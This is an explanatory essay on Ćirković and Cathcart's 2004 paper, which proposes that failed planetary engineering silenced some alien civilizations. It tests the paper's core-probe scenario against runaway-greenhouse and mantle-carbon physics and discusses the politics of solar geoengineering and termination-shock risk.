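# "Geo-engineering Gone Awry": Ćirković and Cathcart on failed planetary engineering and Fermi's paradox

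## The silent Galaxy and the paper's answer

Fermi's paradox is the conflict between the expectation that other technological civilizations would be visible from Earth by now and the absence of any sign of them. This absence, called the Great Silence, includes visitors, radio signals and any engineering large enough to detect across interstellar distances. There are dozens of proposed explanations, and a 2002 book by Stephen Webb covers fifty of them. In some explanations, life or intelligence is very rare. In others, civilizations stay hidden, and in many, they do not last. In *Geo-Engineering Gone Awry* (2004), the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the geographer Richard Cathcart proposed another explanation of this last kind, that some civilizations accidentally destroy themselves while trying to re-engineer their home planet.

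### Time enough to settle the Galaxy

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Historians of the subject disagree about who first formulated the paradox itself. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) credits David Viewing, who spelled out the contradiction in 1975. Ćirković's review of the field, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), credits a much earlier figure, the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

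Fermi's paradox rests on comparing the time a civilization would need to settle the Galaxy with the age of the Earth. Ćirković puts the settlement time at between 1 million and 100 million years. The range is wide because nobody knows how anyone would travel between the stars. The fastest scenarios use self-replicating probes, which arrive in a planetary system, build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward, so the number of probes grows exponentially. The paradox does not depend on such probes, because even 100 million years is only about a forty-fifth of the Earth's age of 4.5 billion years.

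The mismatch gets worse once the ages of other planets come in. Charles Lineweaver, then at the University of New South Wales, worked these out in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* (2001), and Ćirković and Cathcart use his figure. The calculation turns on "metals", the astronomers' word for every element heavier than helium. Rocky planets need metals, the big bang made none, and stars have built up the supply only gradually, so the first stars can have had no Earths. But a star can also have too much of them. Metal-rich stars are more likely to have giant planets in close orbits, and Lineweaver assumed that a giant migrating inwards would destroy any small planet in its way or stop it from forming. For each level of metals he therefore calculated:

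chance of having an Earth = chance of producing one × (1 − chance of destroying it)

He then combined that result with the history of star formation and estimated that Earth-like planets around sun-like stars are 6.4 billion years old on average, give or take 0.9 billion. That is 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, and about three quarters of such planets are older than ours.

Lineweaver's figure describes the whole Universe, not the Milky Way in particular, and it depends on the deliberately simple assumption that a star's chance of producing an Earth rises in proportion to its metal content. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, 2016) instead held the chance constant above a low threshold and included the small, dim stars known as red dwarfs. It found higher mean ages, about 7 billion years for planets of sun-like stars and 8 billion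 for planets of red dwarfs. These averages cover many kinds of galaxy, and the typical planet in the model is in a galaxy dominated by a round bulge of stars, so they don't describe the Milky Way in particular either. Still, in both calculations the Earth is younger than the average terrestrial planet.

If life elsewhere takes as long to produce a civilization as it did here, a civilization on a planet of the average age Lineweaver estimated has had a head start of 1.8 billion years on us. That is long enough to settle the Galaxy at least 18 times, or 1,800 times at the fastest pace. Ćirković writes that these ages, taken at face value, imply that millions of planets in the Milky Way hold civilizations a billion years old or more, but nobody has seen one.

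### The assumption that Earth is typical

The idea that life elsewhere develops on roughly the same schedule as on Earth applies the Copernican principle, the assumption that the Earth and its inhabitants are typical of their kind. Under this principle, the Earth should resemble other rocky planets of its age, and human beings should resemble other observers. The Earth need not resemble a place picked at random in the Universe, which, as Ćirković points out, would almost certainly lie in the empty space between galaxies.

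Ćirković sorts the explanations of the silence partly by whether they keep this assumption. In the first group, there is no silence to explain, because the aliens are already here or have disguised what astronomers see. In the second, the aliens do not exist, which means giving up the Copernican principle, since the Earth would then be very unusual. In the third, which he calls catastrophic, civilizations arise but something stops them from spreading or showing themselves. He puts the 2004 paper in this third group, under self-destruction, in a list of dangers that also includes nuclear war and the misuse of biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

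Short lives fit the silence well. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) presents a model that varies how long each stage of a planet's history lasts, from the lifeless stage through primitive life to a space age, and picks out the combinations under which Earth would probably have had no contact so far. Most of the durations could fall almost anywhere in their range, except the length of the space age, which clustered towards the short end. This result doesn't explain what cuts the space age short, a question Ćirković and Cathcart set out to answer, at least in part.

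### The authors and the paper

Ćirković received his doctorate in physics from the State University of New York at Stony Brook in 2000. According to his 2013 curriculum vitae, he was a research associate at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade when he wrote the paper. The Center for the Study of Bioethics, a Belgrade group to which he belongs, also lists him as an associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cathcart, who gives his affiliation as Geographos in Burbank, later edited *Macro-Engineering* (2006) with Viorel Badescu and Roelof Schuiling, a volume of proposals for reshaping natural systems on a large scale for human benefit. He was not opposed to such schemes, and his earlier publications include a 1981 article entitled "Radioactive Waste Element Liquefying Device for Geologic Fault Fusion".

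Ćirković and Cathcart posted their paper on the preprint repository arXiv in August 2003. The *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published it the following year, in volume 57, pages 209 to 215. The journal version sells for £5, but the preprint, which has the same abstract and runs to 14 pages without figures, is free. The paper was one of several on related themes that Ćirković published in 2004. In another, in the same volume, he asked whether Earths are rare in time and not in space.

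Ćirković and Cathcart use "geo-engineering" to mean any deliberate engineering on the scale of a planet, including work on its interior, and they use "macro-engineering" almost interchangeably. Most people now use "geo-engineering" more narrowly, for deliberate intervention in the climate, such as solar geoengineering, which would cool a planet by reflecting some sunlight away. The scale matters because a project with a local purpose can have a global side effect. In an example from Badescu and colleagues, if engineers dammed off a large ocean gulf and let it evaporate to generate power, the displaced water would raise the sea level around the world.

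The other term is "existential risk", which Ćirković and Cathcart take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a risk that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. (For a civilization elsewhere, its own planet replaces Earth in the definition.) Bostrom contrasts such risks with disasters that humanity could endure, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. A civilization that took ten thousand years to recover from a collapse would still have almost all of a 1.8-billion-year head start, so only a catastrophe with no recovery can help explain the Galaxy's silence. That includes a catastrophe whose survivors could never again build a transmitter or a spacecraft, since they would be as quiet as a dead civilization.

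### The argument step by step

Put in order, the reasoning goes like this.

1. Complex life needs a geologically active planet. Ćirković and Cathcart take this from *Rare Earth*, the book in which Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee argued in 2000 that microbes may be common in the Galaxy but complex life is not. On that account, radioactive elements such as uranium and thorium supply the heat that drives plate tectonics. Plate tectonics in turn keeps carbon circulating between the rocks and the air, which helps to hold the climate steady.
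2. The civilizations that arise on such planets will, at some point in their histories, turn to planetary engineering. The prospect of gain will tempt them, or a danger will force them.
3. They will understand their own planet poorly when they do.
4. Some of the projects will be fatal. The authors' main example is the core probe, a device that the planetary scientist David Stevenson proposed in 2003 and that molten iron would carry down through a crack to the Earth's core.
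5. Some of the civilizations that ought to be visible by now have therefore fallen silent.

If the premise about geology is right, every civilization in the Galaxy lives on a planet with a hot, active interior that stores carbon. An engineer on any of these planets could disturb the same geological conditions that allowed complex life to appear.

Ćirković and Cathcart use the geology in Ward and Brownlee's theory, which they call controversial, but leave its conclusion aside. Ward and Brownlee listed further requirements for complex life, including a large moon to steady the planet's axis and a giant planet at the right distance to deflect comets, and concluded that such life must be very rare. If they were right about all of it, there might be almost no civilizations to have an accident, and we would not need a catastrophe to explain the silence.

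The claims about temptation and ignorance rest instead on the Copernican principle, since humans are the only technological species anyone can study. Human engineers have proposed planetary projects, and we know little about the deep Earth. If we are typical, other species will have had similar ideas and known about as little of their own planets' interiors. Ćirković and Cathcart leave the question open and hope that future work in the sociology of science will show how typical our poor grasp of the geosciences is.

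In the abstract, Ćirković and Cathcart say only that if large-scale geo-engineering is much more dangerous than people had thought, it becomes more plausible that some civilizations in the Milky Way have destroyed themselves with it. In the conclusion they are bolder, and suggest that this fate "has befallen" at least some of those civilizations.

### What "partial" means

Ćirković and Cathcart add failed planetary engineering to the hazards that other writers had already discussed, mainly nuclear war and self-replicating nanotechnology (microscopic machines that copy themselves and could get out of control). They do not claim that failed engineering silenced every civilization. The silence depends on the total risk that a civilization faces from all these hazards together.

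Suppose that each hazard strikes independently and ends a certain share of civilizations, p₁ for nuclear war, p₂ for nanotechnology and p₃ for geo-engineering. The share that comes through is then

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

With made-up numbers, three hazards that each eliminate half of the civilizations they face would leave one in eight, and three that each eliminate nine in ten would leave one in a thousand. A new hazard does not have to explain the silence by itself, because it further reduces the number that survive the others. How low the survival rate must be depends on how many civilizations arose. If there were a thousand in the Galaxy, a rate of one in eight would still leave 125 to be seen. The formula also assumes that the hazards are independent. A species that is careful with nuclear weapons may well be careful with its planet too, in which case more civilizations would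 survive than the formula predicts.

The word "partial" thus covers two claims. The modest one is that planetary engineering has ended some civilizations. The more ambitious one appears only in the paper's last lines, where Ćirković and Cathcart write that it is "just possible" that the combined risk is high enough to explain the total absence of other civilizations.

Ćirković and Cathcart are open about which parts of their case are guesswork. In the abstract they "speculate" on physical and cultural reasons why the danger might be greater on an average planet than on the Earth, and in the conclusion they call those reasons "still very speculative". One of them is that many civilizations may live under permanent cloud and so turn their curiosity downwards. They treat the Earth as typical when they infer that other civilizations will be tempted and ignorant, but as comparatively lucky when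 they suggest that those civilizations face a greater danger than we do.

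## The core probe and the overheated planet

Ćirković and Cathcart describe only one fatal project in any detail, so the core probe is where physics can test their argument most directly.

### Stevenson's proposal

Spacecraft have crossed the Solar System, but nobody has made a comparable effort to explore the inside of the Earth, as Stevenson (2003) pointed out in *Mission to Earth's core*. He proposed opening a crack in the ground and pouring in 100,000 to 10 million tonnes of molten iron, or between an hour's and a week's output of the world's iron foundries. A grapefruit-sized probe would travel down inside the iron.

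Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?*, an interview with Stevenson, gives the crack's starting size as about 30 centimetres wide and several hundred metres long and deep. Opening it would take an explosion of a few megatons, which existing nuclear weapons could supply. Because molten iron is about twice as dense as the surrounding rock, its weight would keep splitting the rock at the bottom of the crack, and the iron would sink to the core in about a week. The probe would measure temperature and composition on the way down and send its findings back as faint seismic waves, since radio waves cannot pass through rock.

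Stevenson meant this as a thought experiment. The full title of his article ends with "a modest proposal", after the satire in which Jonathan Swift suggested that the Irish poor sell their children as food. Stevenson told Scientific American that the proposal was "somewhat tongue in cheek" and "probably impractical", though he had seriously tried to get the physics right. Ćirković and Cathcart took it more literally, as something our civilization had just become able to build.

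They also got the probe's speed wrong. In their paper it descends at "nearly 100 kph" and arrives after about seven days, but at that speed it would travel about 16,800 kilometres in a week, more than the diameter of the Earth. The core begins about 2,900 kilometres down, so a probe that reached it in a week would average about 17 km/h, in line with Stevenson's own figure of 16 to 18. The error doesn't affect their argument, because the danger they describe comes from what the probe leaves behind.

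### Would the crack stay open?

In this scenario, the probe's path becomes a kind of artificial volcano, a "crust-mantle cannon" that shoots greenhouse gases into the air. Carbon escapes from the mantle, the thick layer of hot rock between the crust and the core. Ćirković and Cathcart compare this with a sudden release of methane from frozen deposits, and add that magma meeting groundwater would give off hydrogen. The planet heats up until it resembles Venus.

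None of this can happen unless the crack stays open, but in Stevenson's scheme the pressure of the surrounding rock would quickly seal it behind the sinking iron, as Folger explains in *Journeys to the Center of the Earth*. Soviet drillers met a milder form of this problem at the Kola borehole in northwestern Russia, the deepest hole in the world. About 12 kilometres down, at more than 150 °C, the rock was so plastic that the hole started to close whenever they withdrew the drill. The mantle is far hotter and under far more pressure.

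Volcanoes keep a path open to the surface because their magma is lighter than the surrounding rock and pushes its way up, whereas molten iron sinks. Ćirković and Cathcart do not say what would supply the upward push. Blasting a crack above a full magma chamber might set off an eruption, but the eruption would draw on magma already near the surface and would not need the probe.

### How much carbon could escape?

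Suppose the crack stayed open anyway. For the carbon, Ćirković and Cathcart rely on experiments that Hans Keppler and colleagues published in 2003. According to Physics Today's *Where Do Carbon Atoms Reside Within Earth's Mantle?* (2003), Keppler's team grew crystals of forsterite, the main component of the upper mantle's most common mineral, olivine. The crystals grew in a carbon-rich melt at 1,200 °C but never took up more than one part per million of carbon. The mantle as a whole holds much more than that, so most of its carbon must be somewhere else, probably in carbonates. Carbonates melt easily, and the melt is runny and tends to rise, releasing carbon dioxide as the pressure drops.

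This makes the mantle's carbon more mobile than it would be if olivine held it, which makes the scenario more plausible. Keppler speculated that this carbon could cause a "super greenhouse", but he was thinking of a large melting event, the kind that floods whole regions with lava, not a narrow crack.

The difference in size is enormous. One group of modellers thought a runaway greenhouse conceivable after roughly a hundredfold rise in atmospheric CO2. The air now contains about 425 parts per million of CO2, and each part per million contains 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon, so the total is about 900 billion tonnes. A hundredfold rise would therefore take about 90,000 billion tonnes of carbon, even if the oceans absorbed none of it.

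Now take a crack 0.3 metres wide and 300 metres long that reaches the core, and let all the carbon in an equal volume of rock escape:

- volume: 0.3 m × 300 m × 2,900,000 m ≈ 260 million cubic metres
- mass, at about 4.5 tonnes per cubic metre: 1.2 billion tonnes of rock
- carbon, at 100 to 1,000 parts per million: 120,000 to 1.2 million tonnes

The concentrations are Keppler's, as Physics Today reports them, and they are on the high side. Hirschmann, Armstrong and Hauri (2018), in *Storage of C in olivine and carbonated melting in the MORB source*, put the carbon in the mantle rock that feeds mid-ocean ridges at only about 15 to 40 parts per million, which would give less than 50,000 tonnes. Even the highest figure, 1.2 million tonnes, is about what the world emits from fossil fuels in an hour and falls short of the benchmark by a factor of 75 million. A crack a hundred times as wide and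 as long would still fall short by a factor of 7,500.

Shcheka, Wiedenbeck and colleagues, in *Carbon solubility in major mantle minerals*, cite a total of about 5 × 10²³ grams of carbon in the mantle, more than 5,000 times the benchmark, but getting enough of it out would be difficult. If the upper mantle contains 1,000 parts per million of carbon, an eruption would have to strip all the carbon from a block 300 kilometres on each side to reach the benchmark. Only an eruption that sustained itself long after the probe had passed could do that.

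The Earth has had eruptions on something like this scale. About 252 million years ago, the Siberian Traps erupted several million cubic kilometres of lava, which baked carbon out of the sediments it passed through. Estimates of the carbon released range from several thousand billion to roughly 100,000 billion tonnes, so the highest exceed the benchmark. However, the release took many thousands of years, and the oceans and rocks absorbed much of the carbon during that time. Most marine species died out in the worst extinction on record, but the oceans did not boil away. The Sun was about 2.5 per cent fainter then, but this protected the planet only about as much as halving CO2 would today.

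### Methane and hydrogen

The other gases don't make the scenario work. Ćirković and Cathcart model their "Carbon Dioxide Gas Gun" on the clathrate gun hypothesis. In 2003, the geologist James Kennett and colleagues set out this hypothesis, which proposed that sudden releases of methane from clathrates drove the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. Clathrates, or methane hydrates, are ice-like solids that trap methane under the seabed and in permafrost.

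Later evidence has weakened the hypothesis. The isotopic signature of methane trapped in polar ice indicates that wetlands, not hydrates, were the main source during those warmings. Hydrates remain one possible explanation, along with peat and permafrost, for some older episodes in which the planet warmed by a few degrees. The world's hydrates probably hold at most a few trillion tonnes of carbon, spread across continental margins and the Arctic, so a crack a few hundred metres long would disturb very little of it.

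As for hydrogen, Ćirković and Cathcart calculate that one cubic kilometre of magma at 1,200 °C, reacting with about 180 million tonnes of groundwater, would give off 10¹² moles of the gas. They do not compare this with the atmosphere, which contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air:

10¹² ÷ (1.8 × 10²⁰) ≈ 6 parts per billion

The air contains roughly 530 parts per billion of hydrogen, and a cubic kilometre of magma would add about 1 per cent to that. Doubling the amount would take over 90 cubic kilometres of magma, while the whole crack has a volume of about a quarter of a cubic kilometre. Hydrogen can add water vapour to the stratosphere and disturb the ozone layer, as Ćirković and Cathcart say, but these quantities would have very little effect.

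### How a planet runs away

A planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much energy to space as it absorbs from its star. The Earth absorbs about 239 watts per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. If it warms slightly, it radiates more, and the extra loss of heat stops the warming.

Water vapour can disable this thermostat. Warm air holds more vapour, and vapour absorbs the infrared radiation by which a planet cools. Once the air is hot and wet enough, no infrared from the ground reaches space, and the planet radiates only from a layer high in the atmosphere. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain why that layer's temperature stops depending on the ground's. In an atmosphere of nearly pure steam, the pressure at each level fixes the temperature, just as the pressure in a cooker fixes the boiling point. Heating the surface adds steam at the bottom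 but leaves the upper layers as they were, so the planet gets hotter without radiating more heat to space.

The planet then has a maximum rate of cooling. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) puts most estimates of this limit for an Earth-sized planet between 280 and 310 watts per square metre, though *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) also cites a value of 276. A planet that absorbs more than its limit keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,100 °C. At that temperature the surface glows at shorter wavelengths, which steam lets through, and the warming stops.

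Carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter without adding sunlight, so the planet still has to radiate only the 239 watts per square metre it absorbs, which is below the limit. Goldblatt and Watson therefore concluded that adding CO2 almost certainly could not cause a runaway, and they cite earlier calculations in which even 100 bars, a hundred times the pressure of our whole atmosphere, did not cause one. Absorbing enough sunlight to cause a runaway is also hard. The Earth would have to reflect only 16 per cent of the light it receives instead of about 30 per cent, a change of 45 watts per square metre. Turning all the land into dark ocean would supply 5 of those watts, and removing every low cloud would supply 25.

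### Could greenhouse gases do it anyway?

The weak point in this reasoning is that steam also absorbs sunlight, so a steamy planet would absorb more than 239 watts. Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, recalculated absorption and emission with better data on how water absorbs radiation. They found that a steam atmosphere would absorb 294 watts per square metre and emit at most 282. A planet with the Earth's present sunlight could therefore have two stable climates, the present one and a sterile one under steam, and a large enough push might move it from one to the other. About 100 times the present amount of CO2 could conceivably be enough, though they thought human emissions probably would not be.

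Other modellers soon used similar absorption data with a different method. Their model came close to a runaway at about 12 times the pre-industrial level of CO2, but only on the most alarmist assumptions, and they concluded that the real climate is probably stable. All these models treat the atmosphere as a single average column of air, so they cannot show how winds move moisture or where clouds form.

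Three-dimensional models have mostly made a runaway greenhouse on Earth look less likely. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, found that dry subtropical air lets out heat that a uniformly damp atmosphere would trap. Their simulated Earth entered a runaway only when incoming sunlight, before any reflection, rose from today's 341 watts per square metre to about 375. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) reports that another model stayed stable with up to 21 per cent more sunlight than today. The results differ largely because of clouds, which made the warming worse in Leconte's model. *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024) describes other models in which clouds may prevent a runaway.

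Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, followed a planet through the transition. Adding 376 parts per million of CO2 lowered the sunlight needed to start a runaway from 400 to 375 watts. On the water-covered planet without CO2, cutting the sunlight to 375 watts did not stop a runaway that had begun, but cutting it to 350 did. The Earth receives less than that, which suggests that a planet in our position might recover from the early stages. These experiments started the runaway by increasing the sunlight, not the CO2. The University of Geneva announced that Chaverot would next investigate whether greenhouse gases alone could start one.

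Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, simulated adding CO2 to a planet covered in water. At 1,520 parts per million, less than four times today's level, the climate moved to a state called a moist greenhouse, with the sea surface averaging more than 57 °C and water slowly escaping into space. It settled there and did not become a runaway greenhouse. Cutting the CO2 to 770 parts per million did not bring the old climate back. The real Earth would need more CO2 to make the same transition, because the simulated planet started about 6 degrees warmer.

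In 2009 the climate scientist James Hansen gave the best-known warning of a runaway greenhouse effect, writing that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands and tar shale, would make the fate of Venus "a dead certainty". He withdraws it in *Runaway Climate*, a draft chapter (Hansen 2026). His model had broken down at 16 times the CO2 level of 1950 and had shown climate sensitivity rising at lower levels, and he had taken the two results together as a sign of a runaway. A simpler model that could handle such heat showed no runaway. To end up like Venus, the Earth would first have to lose its ocean, which he expects to take billions of years as the Sun brightens.

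A few researchers still disagree. Karnaukhov, Lyuksyutov and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations of Earth' climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity*, argue that a runaway becomes much more likely once a model includes the CO2 that warming itself releases. The standard feedback formula, which Hansen also uses, shows why this might matter:

warming from doubled CO2 = 1.2 °C ÷ (1 − g)

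Here g is the combined strength of the feedbacks. Hansen puts it at 0.7 to 0.75 today, which gives 4 to 4.8 °C of warming, and as g approaches 1 the warming grows without limit. But most feedbacks are limited, since sea ice can melt only once and peat and permafrost hold a finite amount of carbon. Water vapour is the exception because the ocean is so large, though in Hansen's model it does not produce a runaway by itself. A runaway remains possible in theory, but a vent that released enough CO2 would most likely leave the Earth very hot, with its oceans still in place.

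### Heat that kills people

Warming short of a runaway greenhouse might be enough to wipe out humanity. Ćirković and Cathcart allow that plants could flourish in the new climate while human beings died of heat stress and infertility. In simulations with 16 times the CO2 of 1950, the planet warms by nearly 25 °C, and people could work outdoors in summer only in the mountains. That requires nearly 10,000 billion tonnes of extra carbon in the air, which is about a ninth of the benchmark for a runaway but still 8 million times what the crack could supply.

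Harming complex life in general may be harder. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) uses an average temperature of 40 °C as the point where most organisms with complex cells can no longer complete their life cycles. In its model, reaching that point takes more than 250 times today's CO2, with about 458,000 billion tonnes of carbon in the air and oceans combined. Climate models evidently disagree a great deal about how much warming a given amount of CO2 would cause.

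A catastrophe can help explain Fermi's paradox only if the civilization never recovers. A runaway greenhouse effect would leave nobody alive. With 25 degrees of warming, there would still be refuges at high altitude, near the poles and indoors, and rock weathering would gradually remove the CO2, so survivors might eventually rebuild.

### The probe as a prototype

The core probe fails as an example because the crack closes, and even an open one would release far too little gas to overheat the planet. Ćirković and Cathcart call the probe a "prototype", a stand-in for whatever projects a civilization might start without understanding the dangers, so their general claim does not depend on it. Some other project could still be fatal, but they describe none closely enough to show how it would destroy a planet, and the probe is poor evidence that one would.

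A dangerous project would have to change the planet's energy balance directly, as solar geoengineering is meant to do, or set off a process that could continue without the engineers. Some planets also have a smaller safety margin than the Earth. Goldblatt and Watson note that smaller planets have a lower limit on how much heat they can radiate, and that planets closer to their stars absorb more light. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* adds that a star's gravity can flex and heat the interior of some planets, which can push a planet over the limit even when starlight alone would not. A civilization on a planet close to that limit could destroy itself with a project that the Earth would survive.

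## Why a civilization would take the risk

Ćirković and Cathcart expect a "significant fraction" of civilizations to go ahead with dangerous planetary engineering, because climate change may leave humanity "forced" into some form of geo-engineering and other civilizations could come under similar pressure. In 2003, few people outside climate modelling took the idea of deliberately cooling the planet seriously. It now has investors, lobbyists and organised opponents, so the paper's guess about human behaviour is easier to check.

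### How close humanity has come

The best-studied method of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another material about 20 kilometres up, where it would form a thin haze that reflects a little sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Pinatubo, in the Philippines, cooled the planet by about half a degree after it erupted in 1991.

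Global warming is already creating pressure to try geoengineering. According to *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, the UN Environment Programme expects warming to pass 1.5 °C within years and possibly to peak between 2.2 and 3.6 °C this century. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling methods, including small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million. Hiar (2026) writes in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* that Stardust's investors are betting that governments will eventually pay for the technology. Two former government insiders told him that policymakers in the United States and the European Union were considering it but would not yet say so in public. Lazard (2026) identifies rivalry as another motive in *Planetary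 Power*, since states and companies increasingly seem to want these technologies for strategic advantage.

Resistance has grown too. Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on its use in December 2024, and the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement calls on governments to renounce it. The Royal Society concluded in 2025 that the method could lower global temperatures but could not replace cuts in emissions. Alaska, however, is turning away from bans and towards permits with close oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works*.

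Humans are tempted but have not decided, and one undecided species is little evidence of what fraction of species would go ahead. A reckless minority probably can't go ahead alone. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. As for digging, in 1966 the US Congress cancelled Project Mohole, an attempt to drill through the sea floor to the mantle. Ćirković and Cathcart cite an account of the project titled "Geopolitical Fiasco".

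A civilization without fossil fuels might still overheat its planet. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, point out that nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat. Human energy use has recently grown by about 2 per cent a year, which doubles it every 35 years. If that continued, we would either warm the Earth by about 12 °C by around 2400 or have to cover an unreasonable share of it with solar collectors. A civilization could shade its planet to offset the extra heat. It could also stop growing, and Mullan and Haqq-Misra think such limits to growth may explain Fermi's paradox without any planetary engineering accident.

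### What happens if the cooling stops

Stratospheric particles fall out within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide they offset stays in the air for centuries. A cooling programme therefore has to keep replacing the particles. If it stopped, most of the warming it had prevented would occur within a decade or two, which climate scientists call termination shock. Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira simulated such a failure in *Transient climate-carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering* (2007) and found that warming could reach 20 times the rate at the time, or about 4 °C per decade.

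Nobody would want to stop under those conditions, so Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra looked at a case where people had no choice. In their *Double Catastrophe* (2013), a pandemic, nuclear war or other disaster wrecks the society that runs the programme. The haze then clears, and rapid warming hits survivors who are already struggling. Baum and his colleagues considered human extinction a plausible worst case but stressed that the outcome is hard to predict.

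Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp reached a similar view in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), which compares several ways in which aerosol injection could contribute to a global catastrophe. They thought an unforeseen ecological disaster highly unlikely, though they could not rule it out. They worried most about latent risk. A programme that masks a great deal of warming leaves the world dependent on it, and a large enough shock could then end the programme. They thought a small, well-coordinated programme would add negligible risk.

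The usual reply is that somebody would restart the programme. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that the cooling would fade slowly enough to leave several months to do so, and that the system could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if a few countries kept backup equipment. This is a good answer for policymakers on Earth but a weaker one to Ćirković and Cathcart, because Fermi's paradox is about the extreme cases.

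The better objection is that the shock may be too small to finish a species off. Stopping a programme brings back the warming that it had masked:

masked warming = warming without the programme − warming with it

A programme that held warming at 1.5 °C when greenhouse gases would otherwise have taken it to 3.6 °C would mask 2.1 °C of warming. Mullan and Haqq-Misra cite limits of about 7 °C of global warming for human survival in the tropics and 12 °C for the planet as a whole. If the programme stopped, even a rapid rise to 3.6 °C would stay well below both limits. The double catastrophe becomes more dangerous if a civilization keeps emitting greenhouse gases for centuries and thickens the haze to compensate, though even then some people might survive in cooler places.

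It is still a more believable route to disaster than the core probe, since each step relies on known physics. But it requires an earlier disaster, often one such as nuclear war or nanotechnology, so it should not be counted as a separate hazard alongside them. The cooling programme makes recovery from that first disaster less likely, and would add to the silence by making permanent some collapses that would otherwise have been temporary.

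### When shading the planet is the rescue

Goldblatt and Watson consider the opposite danger, a planet that dies because nobody engineers it. The Sun brightens as it ages and should push the Earth into a runaway greenhouse in around 2 billion years. They write that if such a threat arose, reflecting sunlight might be "life's only hope".

The Sun brightens by roughly 1 per cent every 100 million years. Because this threat would be permanent, stratospheric particles would be a poor remedy. A fleet of small sunshades between the Earth and the Sun could block 1.8 per cent of the sunlight, but each shade would probably last only decades, and even a perfectly maintained fleet would offset less than 200 million years of brightening. Repeatedly steering an asteroid past Jupiter and the Earth would be a more lasting solution, as it would transfer orbital energy from Jupiter to the Earth and move the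 Earth outwards.

This is a stronger reason than climate change to say a civilization would be "forced" to take the risk. By Lineweaver's figures, a typical Earth-like planet is 1.8 billion years older than ours. A civilization still living on one, in an orbit like the Earth's around a star like the Sun, would be nearing the end of the time its planet could naturally support life. It would have to shade the planet, move it or leave. If it chose shades and later lost them, the oceans could evaporate irreversibly.

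But the star would have killed that civilization anyway, and the engineering only postponed its death. A civilization old enough to face this problem has had more than a billion years to show itself, so its eventual end does little to explain why we have never seen it.

### Were older planets more active?

Ćirković and Cathcart suggest two reasons why civilizations elsewhere may run a greater risk than we do. The first is that planets formed early in the Galaxy's history should have contained more uranium, thorium and potassium-40, whose radioactive decay would have made their interiors hotter and more active. The oldest civilizations, whose absence is hardest to explain, would then have had the most dangerous planets. They write that the death rate was "anti-correlated" with geological activity, but this appears to be a slip, because their argument only works if deaths rise with activity.

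Galactic chemistry partly supports Ćirković and Cathcart. In *The Galactic Habitable Zone I. Galactic Chemical Evolution*, Gonzalez, Brownlee and Ward calculated how much radioactive heat Earth-sized planets would produce 4.5 billion years after they formed, which is the right age to compare if civilizations take about as long to appear elsewhere as they did here. Iron has built up in the Galaxy faster than the radioactive elements have, so planets that form later contain a smaller proportion of those elements. If the Earth is typical of planets that formed when it did, a similar planet forming today would produce only 60 per cent of the Earth's present radioactive heat when it reached the Earth's current age. By the same trend, planets that formed before the Earth should have produced more heat at that age.

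The Earth may not be typical, though. In Gonzalez and colleagues' model of the Galaxy's chemistry, without adjustment to fit the Earth, an average planet of the Earth's age produced only 36 per cent as much heat as the Earth does. An older planet would then have needed almost three times the average heating of planets of the Earth's age to match the Earth. Much of the doubt concerns potassium-40, which astronomers cannot measure separately in starlight.

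Decay also removes much of an older planet's early advantage. These are the amounts left in the Earth today, calculated from the abundances that Unterborn, Foley and colleagues (2022), in *Mantle Degassing Lifetimes through Galactic Time*, use:

| Isotope | Half-life (billion years) | Share left after 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Potassium-40 | 1.25 | 8% |
| Uranium-238 | 4.5 | 50% |
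| Thorium-232 | 14 | 80% |

The oldest planets started with nearly twice the radioactive heat of planets that formed when Earth did, but most of that heat came from uranium-235, which would be almost gone before a civilization appeared. In simulations by Unterborn and colleagues, the oldest planets released volcanic gas for only about a billion years longer than the younger ones. The simulations cover planets without plate tectonics, so the exact figure may not apply to a planet like Earth, but the isotopes decay at the same rate on any planet.

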